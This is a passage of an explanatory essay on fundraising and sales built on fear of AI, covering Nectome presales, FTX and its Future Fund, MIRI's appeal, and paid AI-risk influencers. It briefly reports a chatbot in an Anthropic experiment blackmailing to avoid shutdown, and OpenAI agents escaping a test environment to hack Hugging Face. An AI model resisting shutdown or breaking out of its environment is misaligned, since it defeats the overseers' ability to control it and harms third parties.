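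When a reader said the schedule seemed "too good to be true", Nectome replied that it wanted to be fair to early supporters, who were taking a risk by paying before the first center opened. Harms estimated that each preservation would cost the company about $80,000, including $30,000 for storage. At a return of 7% above inflation, $20,000 grows to about $39,000 in ten years, which leaves each card roughly $41,000 short. One client paying the full price would bring in $170,000 more than his preservation cost, enough to cover four cards. So the offer could work, but unless costs fall, it depends on finding later clients who pay full price.

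Several readers connected their interest to AI. One had earlier refused to invest in Nectome because its revenue forecasts seemed wildly optimistic. He was now leaning towards a $100,000 presale, largely because AI-related investments had made him richer and he wanted the company to exist if he ever needed it. Another reader recommended presales to technology workers who expect a singularity, a point after which AI changes the world too fast to predict. A presale is transferable, so they could use it for a parent who fell ill in the next few years.

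Believing that the singularity is near makes the wait for revival look short, but it also makes preservation less likely to matter. If AI kills everyone, the preserved people are lost too, as Harms notes. If it cures most diseases, few people will need preserving. Preservation helps only someone who dies before the cures arrive, in a world that survives to revive him. One 21-year-old who praised Nectome's work thought it more likely than not that he would never need it.

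Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He visited Nectome in March 2026, bought two discount cards and disclosed the purchase to his readers. He also told them about problems that could discourage buyers. By his estimate, the company had about $750,000 at the start of the year and was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year, so without new income it would have run out of money within nine months. A group of investors had recently pulled out, and nobody on the staff had a background in finance, law or marketing. Leaving AI aside, he gave Nectome a 40% chance of collapsing over the next half-century and a 25% chance of transforming the field.

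Harms gave readers better information than William Simon gave New Era's donors, since Simon had never met any of the benefactors he vouched for. But Harms's cards are worth more if other people buy, and he offered to help readers who might want to trade cards later.

Nectome also encouraged resale. A representative wrote under *Less Dead* that the company expected a secondary market and would be "very pleased" if supporters resold $100,000 preservations for $200,000 within six months. People who buy extra preservations to resell, rather than buying the service to use it, are hoping to profit from the work of Nectome's staff, which is close to a criterion in the Howey test for investment contracts. No court or regulator seems to have considered whether the test applies here.

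### Who would pay for the storage

Nectome planned to set aside 100 times the current annual cost of storage for each client and invest it in something like index funds. Harms estimated this amount at $30,000 per client, which implies that storage costs $300 a year. The fund would pay out 1% in the first year, so it could last indefinitely on a real return of just over 1%. One reader thought the money would last only a century, after which the company would have to throw the bodies out or start "a Ponzi scheme with a pyramid of bodies," but it would run out that soon only if it earned nothing above inflation.

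Nectome planned to put money into the fund only when it preserved a client, not at the time of the presale. When Song described the plan, Nectome had preserved no one, so the fund was empty, and the nonprofit that was supposed to hold the bodies did not exist. If the company failed before preserving a presale buyer, the buyer could probably only claim money alongside Nectome's other creditors, unless the laws on prepaid funerals applied.

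Nectome expected another cold-storage firm to take over the care of its already preserved clients, since the fund would make the contract profitable. If the fund were gone too, Nectome would move clients to permafrost or cremate them, depending on what they had chosen beforehand. Some readers worried more about a hostile government or AI reviving them to make them suffer than about being lost, and cremation is meant for them.

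Nectome's rivals already set money aside for storage. Alcor has run a separate fund for long-term care for decades. Alcor charges $220,000 for a whole body, according to Nectome, and $80,000 for a head, plus membership fees. Tomorrow Bio, a European company, charges about the same for a whole body and passes $120,000 of it to a foundation for storage, by one reader's account. That $120,000 is four times what Harms expects Nectome to set aside, though the cost of keeping bodies in liquid nitrogen may explain much of the gap.

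Sparks Brain Preservation, a nonprofit in Salem, Oregon, also uses chemical fixation. Its *Services* page lists $45,000 for a brain and $100,000 for a whole body, with a 20% discount for long-term members and free sign-up. Unlike Nectome, it accepts people who died without planning for it, sometimes days after death. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reliably preserve the connections across an entire human brain. One of its scientists replied to Harms that no organization in the world had yet met that standard.

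### Since the sale closed

A Nectome representative told readers there was a 75% chance the company would be ready to preserve people by July 2026, and a 90% chance by December. In May, the company planned to invite terminally ill volunteers within months, according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026). By early December, it did not seem to have announced a first human client. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a survey of the field published in October, still treated preserving and uploading minds as distant possibilities.

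### Buying the procedure or buying the presale

Nectome promises to preserve people, not to revive them, and says openly that nobody can yet revive a preserved person. Outsiders could check the preservation, because Nectome wants the Brain Preservation Foundation to review every client's case and says it will publish its success rate. The families at Chatsworth had only Nelson's word that their relatives were being preserved. Nobody can check a prediction of revival until someone is revived, which may take a century or never happen.

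For a dying person who can afford $250,000 and accepts the theory, the argument for the procedure is fairly good. Burial or cremation certainly destroys the brain, and ordinary cryonics probably damages it more than fixation does. He would pay when he needed the service, so the company would only have to survive until then, and his storage money would go into the fund immediately. A broken freezer would also do much less harm than it did at Chatsworth, because fixed tissue can withstand weeks of warmth.

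A healthy 30-year-old with a discount card is in a much weaker position. His $20,000 goes to a company that has not opened its first center, and the way out that Nectome described is to find another buyer. The card also costs him the $39,000 he could have had after ten years. If the procedure then sells for *V*, and *p* is the chance that Nectome is still operating and can use the card for him or someone he chooses, the card is worth buying only if

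*p* × *V* > $39,000.

*p* has to be at least 16% at today's list price, or 39% if competition brings the price down to $100,000. The formula applies only to someone who would otherwise have paid that price or who can resell the card for it.

Life insurance is a cheaper way to prepare. Harms pays about $250 a year for a policy that will pay out $250,000 if he dies before 2042, and many insurers will add a clause that releases the money early after a terminal diagnosis. If Nectome had closed by the time he died, the money could go to another provider or to his family.

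## FTX and its fund against AI catastrophe

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, secretly spent billions of dollars of its customers' money. Unlike buyers of a Nectome presale, who know that the company may fail before it delivers, FTX customers thought they had only left their money there for safekeeping. Bankman-Fried had promised to give his fortune away, and in 2022 his foundation's Future Fund granted more than $160 million, some of it to prevent an AI catastrophe. A jury convicted him of fraud, but nobody has charged the people who ran the fund.

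### What happened to the deposits

Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm he had started in 2017. FTX's software let Alameda run a negative balance far larger than it allowed ordinary customers, so Alameda was in effect borrowing from them without their knowledge. According to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026), an appeals court wrote that he reassured customers that their money was safe while "using FTX as his own personal piggy bank". He spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments.

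In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their assets, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. By the trial judge's figures, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried still calls the collapse "a run on the bank", according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). Banks openly lend out deposits, but FTX had told customers that their assets remained theirs, and an exchange that holds everything its customers own can survive a run.

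The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that Kaplan should have let him show that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. It held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

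On September 10 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take his case. In his petition, he challenges prosecutors' use of evidence about victims' losses and calls the forfeiture a "crushing fine", according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The government's response was due on November 16, and the Court does not seem to have decided whether to hear the case.

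Some of Sam Bankman-Fried's investments turned out well. He had put $500 million into Anthropic, and in 2024 FTX's bankruptcy team sold the stake for about $1.3 billion. In July 2026 FTX (2026) announced a fifth round of payments, of about $900 million. This brought total payments to customers with approved claims to 105% of what FTX owed them, though some disputed claims remain.

That percentage refers to the dollar value of customers' holdings on the day of the bankruptcy, when cryptocurrency prices were low. The court valued one bitcoin at about $16,900, so a customer who held one has received roughly $17,700. Two years after the collapse, a bitcoin was worth more than $100,000. Customers have recovered the dollar amount of their claims, but many are still much poorer than if FTX had kept their coins.

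### Earning to give and the Future Fund

Gizmodo (2022) describes effective altruism as research and philanthropy that use scientific reasoning to get the most out of charitable giving. Some of its followers practice earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. On this view, a good trader may help more people by paying for ten charity workers than by becoming one. Many effective altruists also give priority to preventing disasters that could end humanity, because such a disaster would prevent all future generations from existing, and they rank AI among the most likely causes. Bankman-Fried set out to earn to give when he was 20, according to the Future Fund's (2022) announcement that it was open for applications.

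The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could give up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried provided most of the money. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, three colleagues who later pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud, also made major contributions.

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, as Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. AI received 76 of them, more than any other area, but only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Biological risks and recovery from catastrophes got $30 million, and projects to build up effective altruism got $34 million.

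The AI grants paid for ordinary research and training. The nonprofit Ought got $5 million to develop Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. A Cornell mathematician got $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer program for students of machine learning and AI safety, and one researcher got $37,500.

The fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 or more to hand out, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours after screening for harms and conflicts of interest. There is less evidence that recipients checked the fund. Many comments on the launch announcement were about deadlines, but a few university administrators asked for the fund's legal name, address and tax status. One from the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the university could not confirm that the foundation was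 a registered charity. The answers would not have exposed the fraud, but these administrators were at least asking who was paying.

### A prize for changing the fund's mind

On September 23, 2022, the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments about the future of AI. It published the probabilities it wanted people to challenge. It gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labor, would arrive by 2043. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund saw a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential.

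The fund offered $500,000 for an argument that moved the 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. The fund judged the entries itself, but a panel of outside forecasters could award $200,000 to someone the fund had wrongly passed over. The probabilities were the personal estimates of Nick Beckstead, the fund's head, and the announcement admitted that they were not based on a well-tested model.

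The fund offered $1.5 million for arguments that the fear of AI was groundless. Someone merely exploiting that fear would be unlikely to do this, so the prize is good evidence that the fund's staff were sincere. It is little evidence that Bankman-Fried was, because his customers would have been paying for it.

The staff resigned on November 10. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had promised. FTX went bankrupt seven weeks after the contest opened, and Beckstead warned entrants that they were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023), another funder close to effective altruism, later ran a replacement contest with $225,000 in prizes, partly so that people who had already started writing would publish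 their work.

### How far the mission helped the fraud

Alameda might never have started without effective altruists. Bankman-Fried recruited much of its first staff from the movement, and wealthy supporters lent it money. One of them, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, reportedly lent around $100 million in cryptocurrency.

In 2018 many of Alameda's staff left together. In a comment on the resignation statement, someone who knew some of them wrote that they had worried about extreme risks and about Alameda's failure to separate investors' money from its own. A former employee disputed other parts of the comment but thought this part was the most accurate. Another former employee wrote that Alameda had made perhaps $10 million to $30 million from price differences between Japan and other markets, and had lost nearly all of it by the time they left.

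TIME reported in *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* that leaders of the movement heard repeatedly from 2018 onward that he was unethical, duplicitous and negligent. A former employee replied in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda. This is a fair defense against the charge that leaders ignored a known theft, but it doesn't answer the charge that they helped promote a man they had reason to distrust.

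Warnings about Bankman-Fried also did not spread well. A commenter from Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, recalled hearing from almost everyone they spoke to in the leadership that he lied more than most people. Nobody expected fraud on this scale, and people with complaints insisted on confidentiality because they feared he would retaliate. Another commenter who asked around in 2021 heard only that Alameda had been through a hard breakup. Others in the movement were sharing articles about the billionaire who slept on a beanbag and drove a Corolla, although the Lightcone commenter knew that he lived in one of the most lavish properties in the Bahamas. All these commenters were writing from memory after the collapse. The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* concludes that the leaders couldn't have known FTX would collapse but had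 every incentive to ignore warnings.

Most of the people who lost money had probably never heard of the Future Fund. They came to FTX to trade, and they saw a Super Bowl advertisement and endorsements from the quarterback Tom Brady and the basketball player Stephen Curry. Investors had already valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, a month before the fund opened, so the fund's grants can't explain FTX's growth. Bankman-Fried's earlier reputation as a donor may have helped, particularly with journalists and investors. Sequoia Capital, which had invested in FTX, published a long, admiring profile that dwelt on his altruism. But nobody seems to have surveyed customers about why they trusted the exchange.

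"Affinity fraud" is the wrong term for what happened to FTX's customers, because the fraud did not spread through effective altruists' trust in one another. The term better describes how Alameda found its first workers and lenders, but no court has found that Bankman-Fried defrauded them. Unlike the promoters of most affinity frauds, who take money from the group, Bankman-Fried gave effective altruists a great deal of money, so they had a different reason not to ask questions.

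### Grants that had to go back

Creditors could try to recover the grants through clawbacks, as they did after New Era. Under American bankruptcy law, a supplier who was paid a fair price in good faith can usually keep the money, but a charity has less protection because it has typically given the bankrupt company nothing of equal value in return.

By 2024 FTX's bankruptcy team had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to the court-appointed examiner quoted in *FTX examiner report*. The team's lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, though many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters demanding repayment. The fund's June figures list 119 grants under $50,000, totaling $2 million, an average of about $17,000. A contested case could easily cost more than that.

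The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, then the parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It agreed to pay $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI-safety nonprofit, announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law required.

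Another AI-safety group, the Center for AI Safety, was less forthcoming. FTX paid it at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September, and the center rejected a request for information about them, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. In October 2023 FTX asked the bankruptcy court to let it subpoena the center for information about donations.

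The time limit for new clawback suits under American bankruptcy law has since passed. A letter or negotiation does not extend it, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. However, a commenter there thought recipients abroad might still face claims under their own countries' laws.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures said it had tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and its checks on donors. It is unclear how many other charities did the same.

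Better checks on a donor's character might not have changed much. The Lightcone commenter distrusted Bankman-Fried but accepted his money, reasoning that this would leave more of other funders' money for other projects. That argument works only if the money is the donor's own, so a charity also needs to know where a donor's wealth comes from. Another commenter suggested that recipients publish their reservations when they accept a grant, which would at least prevent a donor from buying silence as well as goodwill.

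### Whether a great cause can excuse deceit

In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would play, and would go on playing double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who cares only about the expected total never has a reason to stop. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 Earths if he had won every time, but the chance of that is

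0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.12%.

When Cowen objected that the player would almost certainly end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that the player might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried did not accept rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" and thought the only thing that mattered was producing the most good overall. That view could justify lying, which a willingness to gamble alone would not. Bankman-Fried has never publicly defended the fraud on those grounds, because he denies committing fraud. After FTX collapsed, he told a Vox reporter in private messages that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said he had been referring to the way companies polish their image.

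The argument deserves an answer, whoever held it. If $8 billion could lower the risk of human extinction by even one in 10,000, it would save an average of 800,000 people alive today, as well as people who might be born later. Customers' losses might look small by comparison.

One effective altruist replied under the resignation statement that Bankman-Fried had confused two kinds of risk. A donor who bets his own money can lose only what he has. Someone who secretly bets other people's money can leave the world worse off than if he had done nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the bet succeeds, *G* the good it would then do, and *L* the harm if it fails. Even somebody who cares only about consequences should take the bet only if

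*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

For FTX, *L* included the customers' losses, the broken promises to grantees and the damage to the cause the money was supposed to serve. The person estimating *p* and *G* also wanted to place the bet, and he hid the bet from everyone who might have corrected him. Beckstead, by contrast, had offered large prizes to anyone who could show that his numbers were wrong.

Other effective altruists do not think the matter should be decided by calculation. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who had introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give and advised the fund, wrote after the collapse that the movement had long rejected the idea that good ends justify such means. He condemned what FTX had done and said that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds "he betrayed me", according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*.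 Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had warned that trying to maximize any single idea of the good is dangerous, because people are so unsure what the good is. He thought that effective altruists mostly avoided the danger by being more moderate than their theory, but that safeguard depends on all of them being moderate.

The cause also received very little of the money. The Future Fund's $160 million equals 2% of the $8 billion that customers lost, and the $20 million it had committed to AI by June 2022 equals 0.25%.

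## Donations and products sold on fear of AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, openly asks people for money to work against an AI catastrophe and tells them how it will spend the money. FTX's customers never agreed to pay for such work. Whether a fundraiser or seller commits fraud depends on what they say about the money or the product, not on whether they warn that AI may kill everyone.

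### MIRI's December deadline

MIRI spent two decades mainly researching how to build very capable AI safely. It now campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In December 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years. In its appeal, MIRI (2025) quoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and insist this is not hyperbole. MIRI also told readers that humanity still "has the ability to hit the brakes."

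The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations, and MIRI would lose any part of the match it had not earned by midnight on December 31. MIRI's full target was $6 million, which would raise its expected year-end reserve from $10 million to $16 million, the two years' spending it wanted on hand. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and published a budget with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. MIRI therefore disclosed that it already had more than a year's spending in reserve, which a fundraiser who only wanted to frighten people would probably have left out.

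About 350 donors gave MIRI $1.8 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Less than a third came in before Christmas, and $582,427 came in on December 31 alone. By MIRI's final count, about $380,000 in matching funds was still unclaimed at the start of that day. The average gift was just over $5,000, but only about 50 people gave roughly that much or more, so most gave much less.

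Even with the match, MIRI raised only $3.4 million. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the difference, and soon after, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what the 350 donors had given. Missing the target therefore did MIRI no lasting harm, though the December donors could not have known that when they gave.

John Bennett also raised money at New Era with a matching offer, but he had invented the benefactors. SFF is a real grantmaker and often offers to match donations. AI Safety Camp, a training program, had until March 31, 2026, to claim up to $50,000 in matching funds from SFF. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, had to raise $10,000 before SFF would release any of a $26,000 match.

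Even a real match can give donors a slightly wrong idea of their impact. If SFF matches a $100 gift to MIRI with money it would otherwise have given to a similar group, the donor has added only $100 to AI safety funding, not the $200 he may think. A donor who cares about MIRI in particular still gets what the offer promises, but one who cares about AI safety in general may get only half of it.

### Paying creators to spread the warning

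Some of the money raised on AI risk now goes to people who already have an audience. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One of ControlAI's paid collaborations with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

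SciShow's Hank Green wrote that he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but takes a range of views seriously and wants his audience to hear them. A sponsored video is therefore poor evidence of what its presenter believes, so viewers need to know who paid for it.

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, by the group's founder Andrea Miotti (2026), states that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, and that over 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition. The group's own figures show that donors paid for real lobbying, but not whether the lobbying made a catastrophe less likely.

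The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, had funded 30 creator projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* requires every creator it funds to disclose the support. The Frame Fellowship, a separate eight-week program, requires creators to devote 60% of their output during that time to AI's effects on society, which can include job losses as well as extinction.

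FLI's largest campaign hardly mentions extinction. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced up to $8 million for "Protect What's Human", which began with five states. The campaign's advertisements praise the hands that built America and say that a machine "can't take pride in a hard day's work". The announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. FLI probably chose these themes partly because the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI.

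In September 2026 the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity, but wouldn't tell her who was paying. According to a 2026 Huxiu article on the trade in AI anxiety, the firm had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite, and decided how frightened she should look. She turned the offer down. Nobody has identified the funder, so her account doesn't implicate any of the groups named here.

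American law would have required a label if the firm had hired her to advertise a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that requirement, but Semafor reports that political videos fall under the election regulator and escape it through a loophole. No federal rule makes influencers disclose that a campaign has paid for their support, and only a few states have such a rule, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). FLI's disclosure rule therefore often requires more than the law does.

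### Industry money on the other side

According to the Huxiu article, Build American AI has offered creators $5,000 for an optimistic post. The group is connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and has more than $140 million in political money behind it, according to the article. That is over 17 times the most that FLI planned to spend on its advertisements, though much of the money presumably goes to elections.

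In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles, most of them favorable to the AI industry. Some articles defended chip sales to China, others attacked "AI doomers", and only three argued for caution. Dowdell traced the posts' shortened links through a tracking address apparently used only by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. Most of the posts did not mention payment, but one post that did mention it named Build American AI.

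The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't show which clients paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic has ties to The Midas Project, a critic of AI companies, so it had a reason to look harder at this side than at the other.

### The charge that panic is a business

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made the best-known case against people who warn of AI catastrophe in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published by Techdirt in April 2023. She called their work "Panic-as-a-Business". She wrote that OpenAI's Sam Altman at least uses frightening talk to promote an actual product, while people like Yudkowsky sell the panic itself. In her description, a doomer tells frightened people to support his work because only he and a few others can stop the catastrophe.

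Her charge doesn't require anyone to be lying. Someone who earns a living by warning of a danger has a reason to notice every sign that it is growing and to overlook signs that it isn't. He also faces few consequences for exaggerating. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) quotes the writer David William Silva, who argues that skeptics will complain and write rebuttals, but that believers "are a market". Most warnings also name no date, so there is no day when donors can see that the warning was wrong, as Harold Camping's donors could on May 22, 2011.

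There is good evidence that alarm attracts viewers. YouTuber Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. It got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. In the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research told the director that the model had learned to blackmail "on its own". Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers had gone through hundreds of prompts to get that result. According to the Huxiu article, they had also closed off the model's acceptable options, and it never blackmailed anyone under normal conditions.

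She also cites the activist group Stop AI, which once said on its website that any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations risked causing doom. Dozens of models have since used over 100 times as much computation, and the group dropped the claim. The lack of a disaster doesn't prove there was no risk, but a group that changes its threshold should explain why.

Her argument about money is weaker. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year, she wrote that funders linked to effective altruism had put half a billion dollars into work on AI extinction risk since 2014. But much of that came from a handful of rich people who already believed in the danger, and MIRI's accounts show the same pattern. This doesn't look like a business that makes its money by frightening the public. The more likely problem is that researchers who depend on a few donors may avoid telling them that the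 danger is smaller than they think.

Weiss-Blatt also described the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as almost entirely funded by Elon Musk. FLI says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is funded by an endowment created by a large, unconditional gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021, and that it takes no donations from AI companies.

Her 2023 complaint that these fears rest on no evidence is also out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This falls far short of human extinction, but people had warned about this sort of behavior.

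### What people give up to sound the alarm

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post got more than 150 million views in two days. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company was due to sell stock to the public. Forlini praised him for this but criticized the post because it contained no documents, no examples of misconduct and no proposed law. Giving up the shares is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, since people who are only interested in money don't usually turn it down, but it doesn't make up for the missing details.

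People who stand to gain from AI say similar things. Anthropic's head of alignment replied that Coxon was right about what the company's staff believe, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, shares the fear that AI might start improving itself too fast to control. Weiss-Blatt said Altman's talk of fearsome power helps sell AI, but that explanation doesn't fit someone who has left the industry and surrendered his shares.

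MIRI told donors that producing and promoting its bestseller had cost far more than the book brought in. This shows only that royalties were not the motive, since a book that loses money can still attract donations.

The reply to Weiss-Blatt is least convincing on whether the people who warn will say what would change their minds. The Future Fund did so when it offered prizes for arguments that would move its published probabilities. In its appeal, MIRI names no finding that would lead it to withdraw its warning. Its central claim is about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, which nobody can test directly without taking the risk MIRI warns about. Donors have to judge the argument and smaller, intermediate predictions, such as whether AI systems resist being shut down. They can much more easily check where their money goes.

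### What a fundraiser may not say about the money

The main U.S. ruling on lies about donations is the Supreme Court's *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003). VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans, let its commercial fundraisers keep 85% of what Illinois donors gave. Illinois accused the fundraisers of fraud because they had told donors that a significant share of each dollar would go to the charity's work. They told one donor that 90% or more went to veterans, according to the case-summary publisher Quimbee.

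The Illinois courts threw out the fraud claims. In three earlier cases, the Supreme Court had struck down laws that capped fundraisers' fees, because asking for donations is protected speech and an unpopular or new cause may cost a lot to promote. The free-speech group FIRE explains in its summary that the Illinois judges thought the state was trying to use fraud claims to bring back a cap.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a "bare failure to disclose" the fee to donors is not enough for fraud, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Prosecuting Fraudulent Appeals*. But a state may prosecute fundraisers who deliberately mislead donors about how their money will be used. The state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraiser knew the statement was false and meant to mislead.

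Suppose a caller raises $100 for veterans and keeps $85. The high fee alone doesn't make him a fraud if he says only that veterans need help. But if he says that $90 will reach veterans, he has lied, and a bank statement can disprove his claim.

The same rule would apply to a group that collects money to prevent an AI catastrophe. MIRI can lawfully spend $3.2 million on outreach because it told donors it would. If it had promised to spend nearly all its money on laboratory research, the same spending could be evidence of fraud. A court would not have to decide whether superintelligence will kill everyone, just as the jury in *Ballard* did not have to decide whether the defendants' religious claims were true.

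### Newsletters and supplies for a collapse

Anyone who sells survival goods on fear of AI needs buyers to expect a collapse that some people live through, not an extinction. The same was true of Jim Bakker's buckets of food. Sam Altman said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water and gas masks, plus land in Big Sur he could fly to. An AI attack was one of the disasters he and his friends talked about. These supplies would be just as useful after an earthquake, and as with Bakker's food, a seller who describes them accurately commits no fraud.

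An investment newsletter can also use fear, for instance by warning that AI will wipe out the reader's job or pension and offering to name the few stocks that will survive. American law leaves publishers largely free to do this. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a genuine newsletter giving the same general advice to every reader doesn't have to register as an investment adviser.

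That exemption doesn't cover lying about facts. In 2002 a newsletter publisher sold a $1,000 report that predicted a stock would soar on a particular day, and falsely claimed that a company executive had confirmed the date. An appeals court upheld a fraud judgment against the publisher over that claim in 2009, in *SEC v. Pirate Investor*. The stock had nothing to do with AI, but a newsletter that invents a source inside an AI laboratory would run the same risk, while one that only predicts a crash it believes is coming would not.

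AI companies can also profit from fear of their own products. In 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, warning that the most advanced AI had crossed a dangerous threshold while offering paid access to 12 organizations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business. The Huxiu article treats the warning as a way to justify the price. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and these customers employ engineers who can test the model, help that a frightened retiree reading a newsletter doesn't have.

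### Stores that were supposed to run themselves

The FTC's best-known cases about AI and income involve promises of easy money. In September 2024 the agency announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies it accused of using AI to deceive people. One was against Ascend Ecom, whose operators, William Basta and Kenneth Leung, offered to set up and run customers' online stores on Amazon, Walmart and other sites.

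According to the FTC's complaint, customers paid tens of thousands of dollars to start a store and tens of thousands more for stock. Ascend told them that its own software and AI would make the stores succeed, and that owners could expect a five-figure monthly income by the second year. Almost nobody earned that much, and many ended up with empty bank accounts and large credit card debts. Ascend had also guaranteed to buy back any business that failed, but the FTC alleged that it often refused and threatened to withhold the money from customers who posted bad reviews. The FTC put the losses at $25 million or more. Basta and Leung later settled and accepted a permanent ban on selling business opportunities.

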